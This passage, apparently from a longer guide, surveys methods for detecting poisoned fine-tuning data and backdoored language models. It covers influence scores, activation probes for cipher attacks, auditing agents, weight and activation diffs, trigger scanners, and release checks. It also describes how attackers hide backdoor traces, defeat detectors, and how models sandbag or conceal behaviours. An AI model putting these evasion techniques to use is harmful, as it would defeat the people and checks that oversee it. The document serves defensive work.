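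Influence functions had a poor record on language models until recently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, hid 20 harmful examples among harmless ones and checked whether the example ranked most influential on a harmful answer was one of the 20. On Llama-2-7B, three influence methods succeeded at least 92% of the time when half of the data was harmful, but at most 7% of the time when only 8% was harmful. The researchers blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had finished, and the fact that a large change in weights doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour.

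Simply comparing representations worked much better, ranking a harmful example first about 98% of the time. But it ranked only about half of the harmful examples near the top for Llama, and 16% for Mistral-7B. The method is therefore better at finding a first harmful example than at finding all of them. The harmful training examples resembled the harmful test questions, which made the comparison easier.

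Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) later got better results in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They fine-tuned nine models to summarise documents, using data in which 10% of the summaries had the wrong tone, abusive language, false facts or biased descriptions of people. They estimated how much each example influenced the model's summaries of 1,000 clean documents and ranked the examples accordingly. The top 20% of the ranking contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the type of poison. Automatic checks then compared each summary in that top 20% with its document, for example to see whether the facts matched.

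The shortlist saves a lot of reading but misses some of the poison. With 500 poisoned examples among the retailer's 5,000, it would miss between 70 and 145. Either number could be enough for a backdoor, and the clean data around the poison might strengthen it, as in Clarke and colleagues' dilution study. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the whole process found 84% to 94% of the poison. That is a larger share than the shortlist contained, so the figure presumably counts only poisoned examples that reached the shortlist. The equivalent rate fell from 90% to 74% when the researchers spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low levels of influence.

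Screening was useful but incomplete in other tests. In *f-INE* (2025), the top 20% of ranked training examples contained more than 60% of those written to make a model negative about Joe Biden. The figure was 44% for an older method and would be 20% for a random ranking.

### Scoring a million examples

These methods used to require too much computation for large datasets. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, computed compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They left out the Hessian and used only the last four of the model's main processing blocks, which avoided most of the gradient computation.

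The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers on other subjects from models already trained on the insecure code, then scored each code example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of those answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral, but only 60.4% for Qwen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the Qwen result is too weak for judging individual examples.

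A weak score can still be useful for removing data in bulk. The same researchers removed the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to a standard automated attack and about as capable. Removing examples that a language model had judged unsafe helped less. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, including failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which more than 70% of attacks succeeded against a model trained on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen by their gradients, compared with 13% after training on 100 random ones.

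Losing a fifth of a million examples is acceptable, but the retailer could lose 1,000 conversations that it needs, including every one about some rare type of complaint. It should read the highest-scoring conversations before deciding whether to remove them.

The simpler score is sometimes good enough. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores by removing examples and retraining, which could greatly strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. Rating how harmful each example looked also identified examples that mattered. Influence scores worked best when they came from the model being trained, so the retailer can't rely on scores from a small open model if it plans to tune a different one. *Concept Influence* (2026) found a similar limit for a method that needs less compute and scores examples by their activations. This method did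 well when the training data resembled the test questions, but when the data differed, it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

All of these methods except Thota and Nilizadeh's need an example of the bad behaviour. They work well for tracing a strange answer that a customer has already reported. They help less before release, when the retailer doesn't know whether there is a backdoor or what it does.

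### Probes and the CIFR benchmark

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training the probe means finding weights that give high probabilities to known harmful cases and low ones to harmless cases.

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect malicious customers who teach a model to answer harmful requests in a covert encoding. Neither the training data nor the later requests look harmful to an ordinary classifier, but the tuned model has to understand the requests to answer them, so its activations may reveal what they mean. The researchers built CIFR, a benchmark of both malicious fine-tuning jobs of this kind and ordinary ones.

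They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, for each job. They trained the probe on combined activations from eight of these models: four tuned on ordinary data, such as general questions and protein science, and four on encoded harmful data. The probe read the activations at layer 32 for the last token (word or piece of a word) of each request. Training on several models at once was important because the probe had to learn signs of harm that stay the same from one tuned model to another.

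The researchers then tested the probe on models it had not been trained on. Three came from ordinary jobs. Two came from malicious jobs with new variants of familiar encodings, and one used an encoding from a new family. They also made sure no test request had appeared in training in the same encoding.

| Test | Probe's accuracy | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Four familiar encodings, new requests | 100% | 0% |
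| New variant of a familiar encoding | 96.8% | 0% |
| Another new variant | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| New family of encodings | 99.5% | 0% |
| Three new ordinary models | 99.6–100% | 66–99.8% |

The researchers summarise this as over 99% accuracy, which is true of the average but not of the 96.8% result. A general-purpose language model, given examples and told to watch for encoded messages, matched the probe on most encodings but caught only 81% of harmful requests in one held-out encoding and 46% in a familiar one. A probe trained only on plain text did badly on new encodings, but adding a single family of encodings to its training data greatly improved it.

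The 99% figure comes from applying the probe to requests sent to models that had already been tuned, not from screening an uploaded file. A provider could run the training examples through the tuned model and apply the probe to them, but the tests didn't measure how accurate that would be. The figure also doesn't cover attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it, other ways of hiding harmful content, or backdoors that respond to harmless requests, such as the one that sends the retailer's customers to a fraudulent page. All the results come from one base model.

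Small error rates also add up when a probe checks every request. At 99.6% accuracy, its lowest on an ordinary model, it would make 400 mistakes in every 100,000 requests. Youstra and colleagues suggest using two thresholds, so the provider rejects only the highest-scoring requests and sends those in the middle for another check.

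## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

Screening the training examples cannot detect some kinds of poison, so the retailer should also test the finished model. Testing shows how the model behaves, whatever its training data looked like, but only on the inputs the testers try.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A standard safety test sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it answers. The test usually exposes a model that has lost its safeguards altogether, but it exposes a backdoor only if a request contains the trigger. One of the Llama models that Souly and colleagues backdoored refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, so it would have passed.

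Asking more questions helps only if the trigger is fairly common. If one customer message in 10,000 contains it, a test of 1,000 real messages has a 90% chance of missing it. If the trigger is a string that no customer would type, testing with real messages will never reveal it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover backdoors, because there are too many possible inputs.

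Comparing the tuned model with its base model makes odd results easier to interpret. Suppose the retailer's assistant answers 12 of 330 harmful requests. If the base model answers the same 12, the fine-tuning probably didn't cause the failures. If the base model refuses all of them, something in the training weakened the assistant's safeguards. Neither model should be able to read a message in a made-up code. If the tuned model answers one fluently, it almost certainly learned the code from its training data.

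The comparison has two limits. Most of the differences will be ones the retailer wanted, such as its house style. And if the base model already had a backdoor, the comparison won't reveal it, because both models will behave alike.

### An AI agent as auditor

A tester who can read the training data has a big advantage over one who works from a fixed list of questions, because the data often contains the trigger. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini gave an AI agent the dataset, the base model and the tuned model, and asked it to investigate and give the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would choose a threshold and flag any job that scores at or above it.

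The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that is now old, with written instructions but no special training. The researchers didn't use the larger Claude Opus 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material. They tried different combinations of six tools:

| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data viewer | Read training examples one at a time |
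| Data summary | Have a smaller model read the whole dataset in chunks and report suspicious examples |
| Model queries | Send the same message to both models and compare the answers |
| Standard safety test | Measure how often a model answers 330 harmful requests |
| Adapted safety test | Run the same test with a suspected trigger, instruction or encoding added to each request |
| Python | Run short programs, for example to decode text |

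The adapted test allows the agent to confirm a backdoor. If the agent finds that every piece of insecure code in the dataset comes after the same phrase, it can add that phrase to all 330 requests and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had tuned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight were malicious. Two dropped their safeguards when they received a particular instruction, and two had learned to exchange harmful material in encoded form. One had learned to write insecure code, and another did so only after a trigger. One was trained on lists of numbers from a misaligned model, a case of subliminal learning. The last was trained on 10 attack examples hidden among 990 ordinary ones.

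The other five models were fine-tuned on harmless data: general instructions, a public collection of helpful answers, protein science, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent's score for a model could vary between audits, so the researchers audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools. That made 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones per combination.

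### What the agent detected

With the fullest set of tools, the agent flagged 56.2% of the malicious audits (90 of 160) at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the detection rate for each combination at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
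| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, queries and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, queries, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Data, queries, adapted test, summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. The agent did much better with the data alone, but it still missed three quarters of the attacks. Giving it both did not help by itself, but its results improved greatly when it could also run the adapted test or get a summary of the whole dataset.

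In the 1% column, adding the summary to the adapted test cut the detection rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. The agent's skill probably did not change that much. The swings more likely arose because 1% of 100 harmless audits is a single audit, so two or three harmless audits with very high scores can leave no useful threshold. At 5%, the three combinations are within three percentage points of each other.

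The 56.2% figure is therefore best read as "roughly half". The false positive rate is even less certain, because the 100 harmless audits covered only five datasets, and a real provider's customers would upload thousands of different ones. (Even a true rate of 1% can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare.)

### Pooling ten audits

A single audit can go wrong if the agent fixates on a few strange examples. Egler and colleagues therefore tried running ten audits of the same model and giving the reports to a main auditor. The main auditor could also read the full record of each audit and investigate further before giving the final score.

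Using only the data and model queries, this pooled audit detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. At a false positive rate of 5%, the gap was smaller, at 55.8% against 40.4%. Pooling seems to help mainly by removing the occasional extreme score for a harmless model, which matters most to a provider that must avoid blocking honest customers.

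A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. At that rate, ten audits and a main auditor would cost somewhat more than $10, probably less than a tenth of what an expensive job costs. Adding the adapted test to a pooled audit might work even better, but the researchers used only the two basic tools.

### The hardest attacks

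With the fullest set of tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once, but it caught some much more often than others. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect because the data was only lists of numbers. When the agent did flag it, this was often because the wording of the requests for numbers looked like an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The agent then used that wording to get harmful answers from the model, which is fairly close to how the researchers who discovered subliminal learning had brought out misalignment.

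The ten attack examples among 990 ordinary ones were hard to find because an agent that reads only a few examples will probably see none of the ten. The data summary solved this problem because a model read every example.

The agent performed best on the encoded attacks. In one audit, it read three training examples, worked out the code, and sent both models an encoded harmful request. The base model gave a confused reply, while the tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code. The other encoding was harder for the agent because it had to track words across a much longer text.

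Backdoors that produce insecure code when triggered received some of the highest risk scores. The researchers suspect that Claude had read about this kind of backdoor during its own training, so the agent might do worse on a backdoor that doesn't resemble a famous experiment.

### Why harmless models looked dangerous

Some of the agent's false alarms were reasonable. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Qi and colleagues had already found that tuning on general instructions can weaken a model's safeguards, and the agent sometimes noticed this. Insecure code can be harmful even when someone wrote it for teaching. The agent was more clearly wrong about the protein model, because it treated the model's data as false medical information.

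A provider could reasonably want to know about most of these cases, but it should not treat them as attacks. If the retailer's assistant has lost some of its safeguards by accident, the retailer needs a warning and advice on retraining. The score alone doesn't distinguish an accident from an attack, so someone has to read the agent's evidence.

Better auditing tools can make it harder to tell whether a model has been poisoned, because a skilled enough auditor can get a harmful answer out of almost any model, including one that nobody has tampered with. Giving the base model the same prompts partly helps, because it shows whether the weakness was there before fine-tuning.

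### Newer auditors

Audit results depend on the choice of auditor model. When it could inspect the data and query the model, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than Claude's 20.3%. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, gave harmless models suitably low scores but was poor at eliciting harmful behaviour from malicious ones.

All three are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole experiment with the best models of 2026. The closest test is in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), where more recent auditors reliably flagged older attacks that used harmless-looking data, but nearly all the auditors missed a new one. Egler and colleagues also expected attackers to try to mislead or distract the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, though a more determined attacker might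 succeed.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests which tools most help an agent find hidden behaviours. It contains 56 models that have such behaviours and were trained not to confess them. Several tools that worked well on their own did not help an agent that had to decide how to use them. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals, especially ones in which another model wrote a wide variety of test messages.

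Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained tuned models to describe themselves. They made several hundred copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing mistakes only when someone asks it to fix spelling. They trained one small set of adjustments, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. A defender can attach the same adapter to a new model tuned from the same base and ask the model what is unusual about it, without seeing the training data.

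On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct. The researchers also tested the adapter on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in an encoding. The adapter succeeded in 57.8% of runs and caught seven of the nine models at least once in five runs. It reported that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but it never mentioned the encoding.

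The adapter's 57.8% and the auditing agent's 56.2% measure different things. The adapter's figure counts success within five guesses about models that were all malicious, so it comes with no false positive rate. The adapter often describes behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones it saw in its own training. For example, Shenoy and colleagues used it to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. It reported sandbagging in 33% of answers from two models that did it, and in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours.

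The adapter takes few resources to use, but creating it requires hundreds of specially trained models. Its performance also varies with the kind of tuning. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested the method on eight tuned models, one of which had no hidden behaviour, and the method's report rate ranged from 100% to 0%.

### Comparing the insides of two models

An agent can only find behaviour that it can get the model to show. Looking inside the model avoids this problem, but the defender needs more access to it. The retailer would again need an open model for most of these methods.

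| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Output comparison | Detailed word probabilities from both models |
| Activation comparison | Internal activity of both models |
| Weight comparison | Files of both models |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | Files of the tuned model |

Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced a simple activation comparison, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the base model and the tuned model and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position j, they calculated

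d_j = average of (tuned activations − base activations)

The difference d_j was not close to zero on unrelated text, as it should have been if tuning had changed only how the model handles one subject. When the researchers translated the difference into words, the words often named the subject of the training data. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers magnified the difference and added it back into the model as it wrote, the model produced text much like its training data.

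Activation comparison even worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, producing the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The auditing agent had done worst on this kind of case, known as subliminal learning, because neither the data nor ordinary questions revealed much. Activation comparison could therefore be a useful addition to an audit.

Across 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, an agent that received these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, all of these models were trained on narrow data, and mixing in unrelated text during training mostly removed the trace. The retailer's assistant would be harder to check, because even if 50 of its 5,000 examples were poisoned,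 the comparison would mainly show that the model had learned about orders and returns.

Comparing outputs requires less access. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run ordinary text through the original and tuned models and identify words that the tuned model consistently makes more likely. Their method found more than a third of the biases that researchers had deliberately trained into models, without using prompts about any of them. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) can work with only the five most likely tokens at each position, but the auditor has to supply a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

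Weight comparison needs no text at all. The defender subtracts each table of the base model's weights from the same table in the tuned model and splits the difference into simple parts:

W_tuned − W_base = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity that the changed layer responds to, u is what the change adds to the model's activity in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. (The raised T means that v is written as a row.) The defender takes the few strongest parts and translates each u into words.

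### Which comparison works best?

Until recently, researchers tested each of these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared them on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each method produced a ranked list of 72,558 words, and the score was the position of the first word that named the hidden behaviour. They then repeated the test with versions of the backdoors that an attacker had trained to hide their traces on ordinary text. These are the results for a backdoor that made the model bring up whales:

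| Method | Position of first whale-related word | After hiding the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Output comparison | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activation comparison | 131 | 13,983 |
| Basic weight comparison | 28 | 17 |
| Weight comparison with a better translation into words | 1 | 1 |

The better translation accounts for how the model's later layers transform what an earlier layer adds. Across all the backdoors and their disguised versions, it ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. But a different disguise hid the backdoor from weight comparison, though not from the other two methods. No method worked against both disguises, so a defender with the necessary access should combine weight comparison with one of the others.

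Detection would be harder in practice than these positions suggest, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A retailer testing a customer service model would be suspicious if "whale" came first in the list, but probably not if "refund" did, even if the backdoor concerned refunds.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked whether the methods were finding the backdoor or just the subject of the training. For each backdoor, they trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The whale words did not rank high for the control. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, though, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high for the control too, so they showed only that the training had involved refusals. A provider could reduce such false alarms by comparing each suspect model with harmless models tuned on similar data, as well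 as with the base model.

### Scanning for the trigger

A trigger scanner searches for the input that sets off the hidden behaviour, whereas the comparisons above mainly look for the behaviour itself. Finding the trigger gives stronger evidence because anyone can then try it and watch the model change. Microsoft researchers published a trigger scanner in February 2026, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The scanner needs only the tuned model's files, without the base model, the training data or any idea of what the backdoor does.

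The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data by giving it only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples, so the output frequently contains the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring pieces of text and cuts them into short candidate triggers.

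Next, it puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

A measures the model's attention to the candidate as it processes the rest of the prompt. Attention determines how much each part of the input influences the others, and a backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from everything else. E measures the model's uncertainty about its next output, which falls sharply if the trigger always produces the same answer. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measure. A real trigger should make all three measures low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

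Finally, it tries those ten candidates on the model. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to different questions suddenly alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. The table compares it with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the four main groups of models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the fixed output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

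| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of those cases, the trigger it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still worked. Most of its failures happened because it did not pick out the trigger from the repeated text or did not rank it among the top ten candidates.

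None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 20%.

The scanner benefited because part of a trigger could activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, any single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Backdoors in other models were less responsive to inexact triggers, and one that Souly and colleagues planted usually did not activate when the trigger was slightly wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

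Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the output is always the same, so it would suit the retailer's example fairly well, where a phrase always produces a link to one fraudulent payment page.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Some backdoors respond to a subject or situation instead of particular words, which makes the trigger much harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the defender already knew the bad behaviour, and tried to find the trigger by working backwards from that behaviour inside the model. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

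Finding inputs related to a trigger may be useful even if the trigger itself isn't found. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding such inputs. The method ranked phrases about deployment first on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, although none of those phrases activated the backdoor. A tester who saw the list would at least know which subject to investigate.

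### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that a defender can sometimes find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights from fine-tuning acts on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to a trigger, the effect should be unusually strong for the trigger's tokens.

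The raw measurements are almost useless, because any two models tuned from the same base look alike. Even for two harmless models tuned on unrelated data, the rankings of all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar solved this by measuring about five harmless tuned models as well and calculating

z = (suspect's score − average harmless score) / standard deviation of the harmless scores

The token with the highest z is the method's guess. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method chose "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters each.

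It is unclear whether this method would work on the much larger models that companies use. Khilar cites a different weight-reading detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who knows the method described above can also train a model to defeat it. In a test with eight models trained this way, the method never identified a correct token, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

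Mathematical proofs also show that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently, even with full access to the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they don't necessarily apply to an attacker who can only add examples to a training file.

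## Deployment timing and release checks

Tests protect customers only if someone runs them before the release. The retailer can check this by comparing the times in its training log, test records and deployment log.

### Suspicious timing

The clearest warning sign is a model released too soon after training to have been tested. If the retailer's tests take 40 minutes, a model that reaches customers 12 minutes after training can't have passed them. The cut-off for an alert should therefore depend on how long the tests take. A release with no recorded test result is just as suspicious, however long after training it happens.

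The hour of the release is weaker evidence. Many companies set a change window, a period when staff may release software because enough people are at work to notice a problem. A thief or dishonest employee has a reason to avoid those hours, but so does an engineer who doesn't want to disturb customers at a busy time.

A job deserves a closer look if someone skips a required step, supposedly for lack of time, or if it starts soon after its submitter gains new permissions. An attacker using a stolen account may first need to expand its permissions, but new employees also tend to start work soon after they get access.

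These signs are most useful against employees and account thieves. A malicious customer can test and release a model on any schedule, and an outsider's poisoned data goes through the retailer's pipeline at the normal pace.

### One Friday evening

Suppose the retailer allows releases from Monday to Thursday between 10:00 and 16:00. This is what its logs might show for one Friday:

| Time | Event | Alert |
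|---|---|---|
| 17:20 | An administrator gives an engineer's account the right to train and deploy models | None |
| 17:45 | The account uploads a file and starts a job | Job started within a day of a permission change |
| 21:10 | The job leaves the provider's queue and training begins | None |
| 21:50 | Training ends | None |
| 21:56 | The account records an exception to the release tests, giving the reason as "urgent" | Exception that nobody else approved |
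| 22:02 | Customers start getting answers from the new model | Release 12 minutes after training; no test on record; release outside the change window |

The retailer gets five alerts, but they are weaker evidence than five unrelated alerts, because anyone rushing to release a model that evening would probably trigger the last four together.

All of this could have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the retailer shortened its returns period at noon, and the assistant was still promising refunds under the old terms. A new engineer might then have been given access, submitted corrected examples and released the new model as soon as it was ready. An analyst can check this by looking for refund complaints made before 17:20, asking the administrator why the engineer needed access, and comparing the uploaded file with the last approved one. If the only new examples are about returns, the explanation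 becomes more believable, though someone still has to read them.

### Automatic releases, queues and time zones

Quick deployment is often a result of automation. Customers of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications on Azure, can choose automatic deployment when they submit a fine-tuning job, so a model can go live as soon as training succeeds. Microsoft recommends this to customers who plan to evaluate the model after training, since they need to deploy a hosted model before they can send it questions. An alert for every quick deployment would therefore flag many models that are only waiting for their tests. It makes more sense to raise the alert when users' messages start going to the new model.

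Small jobs are also fast. In a sample record that OpenAI publishes for developers, the job starts 24 seconds after the file upload and finishes about 15 minutes later, when the model is ready to use.

The same record shows how time zones can mislead. The job started at 22:42 Coordinated Universal Time, which many logs use, but that was 15:42 in San Francisco. A rule that ignored the submitter's location would treat an ordinary afternoon job as a late-night one.

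A fine-tuning job may end at an hour nobody chose. OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025) records a slowdown that began on a Friday and lasted until Saturday evening, so a job submitted on Friday afternoon could have finished on Saturday. Microsoft's cheapest training option uses spare computing capacity and may pause a job and resume it later. The useful times for an out-of-hours alert are therefore when someone submitted the job and when someone released the model.

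### Turning a clue into a rule

After an alert about timing, an analyst still has to work out whether anything was wrong. A release check can settle part of that question in advance. The retailer's release program could block customers' messages from reaching a model unless that exact version has a passing test result dated after training ended. An honest engineer in a hurry would then have to wait 40 minutes. If an untested model still reached customers, either someone bypassed the check or the check failed, and either would justify an investigation.

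This rule depends on the order of events, not the time of day, so it works in every time zone and for automatic releases. The test result must identify the exact version tested because one job can produce several usable models. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three checkpoints, and testing the final model doesn't show that an earlier checkpoint is safe.

Teams need a way to handle urgent problems without skipping the tests. In the refund example, the retailer could switch back to an earlier tested version that gave the right answers, or temporarily send refund questions to human staff. If it must allow exceptions to testing, a named second person should approve each one, and it should expire after a few hours. Otherwise, an exception made for one emergency can let an untested model through months later.

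### Azure's and OpenAI's automatic checks

Some providers already run release checks of their own. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the sequence on Azure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4:

1. When the customer imports training data, Azure screens it for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts.
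2. After training, Azure holds a simulated conversation with the tuned model and measures how often its answers are harmful in the same categories.
3. If the rate is too high in any category, the customer can't deploy the model.

If a job fails either check, the customer isn't charged and gets a message naming the categories that failed. Customers can't change the thresholds. Azure keeps only the final verdict, so customers can't later look up how close a model came to failing.

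OpenAI also screens training files and tests finished models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories, including threats, illegal activity, propaganda and sensitive data. OpenAI blocks deployment if the failed answers in any category exceed that category's threshold. Customers can find each category's results in the fine-tuning job's event log.

| | Azure | OpenAI |
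|---|---|---|
| Checks on training data | Yes, in four categories | Yes, against its usage policies |
| Checks on the tuned model | Yes, in four categories | Yes, in 13 categories |
| Result of a failed model test | No deployment | No deployment |
| Explanation of a failed model test | Names of the failed categories | Names of the failed categories, with results in the event log |

These checks are mainly useful against customers who train openly harmful models, and for warning honest customers whose models have lost their safeguards. Neither check is likely to catch the backdoor in the retailer's assistant, for the same reasons that content classifiers and standard safety tests tend to miss it. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests.

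OpenAI's checks will soon matter less because it is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and the remaining customers won't be able to start jobs from 6 January 2027.

### When harmless jobs fail

Developers' complaints give some idea of how these checks affect honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer on OpenAI's forum describes retraining on a dataset that had previously passed, with the same settings and the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), but this time the model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, and that a rejected job might not succeed for a day or two.

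Fine-tuning jobs sometimes fail because the safety test itself stops with an error. This happened to several developers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, so the failures were not evidence of whether their models were safe. One developer asked for a record of what OpenAI had changed to fix the problem, but the person who had announced the fix had no more information. Another developer later reported the same error.

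Other developers could not find out what was wrong with their data. The dataset in *Fine-tuning blocked* worked with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI rejected it as unsafe for newer models. The developer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged hardly any. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a developer reports cutting a dataset from 120 examples to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. A model trained on an eighth of the data may be much less useful.

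A check can also reject examples that a project needs. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that failed because Azure found 70 violent examples. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. It already had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on deployed models, but the approval didn't cover the checks on training data.

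These posts can't show how often the checks are wrong, because people whose jobs failed are far more likely to post than people whose jobs succeeded, and some of the rejected datasets may have been harmful. Neither company appears to have published a false positive rate. Both have a reason to keep their explanations vague, since details would help attackers as well as honest customers.

Chance could explain some of the inconsistent results. Microsoft warns that even jobs with the same seed and settings occasionally produce different models. A model's answers can also vary from one test to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether the safety scores of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints stayed consistent when the random seed, the amount of training or the random choice of words changed.

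Suppose a test asks 200 questions and fails any model that gives more than 10 harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time would pass about 58% of these tests and fail the rest, even though the model hadn't changed. The retailer should therefore save the score as well as the pass or fail result, and ask more questions when the score is close to the limit.

False positives also make a check less effective. If harmless jobs fail every week, the retailer's engineers will probably start resubmitting failed jobs without investigating, and they may then miss a poisoned one.

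### Passing today and failing later

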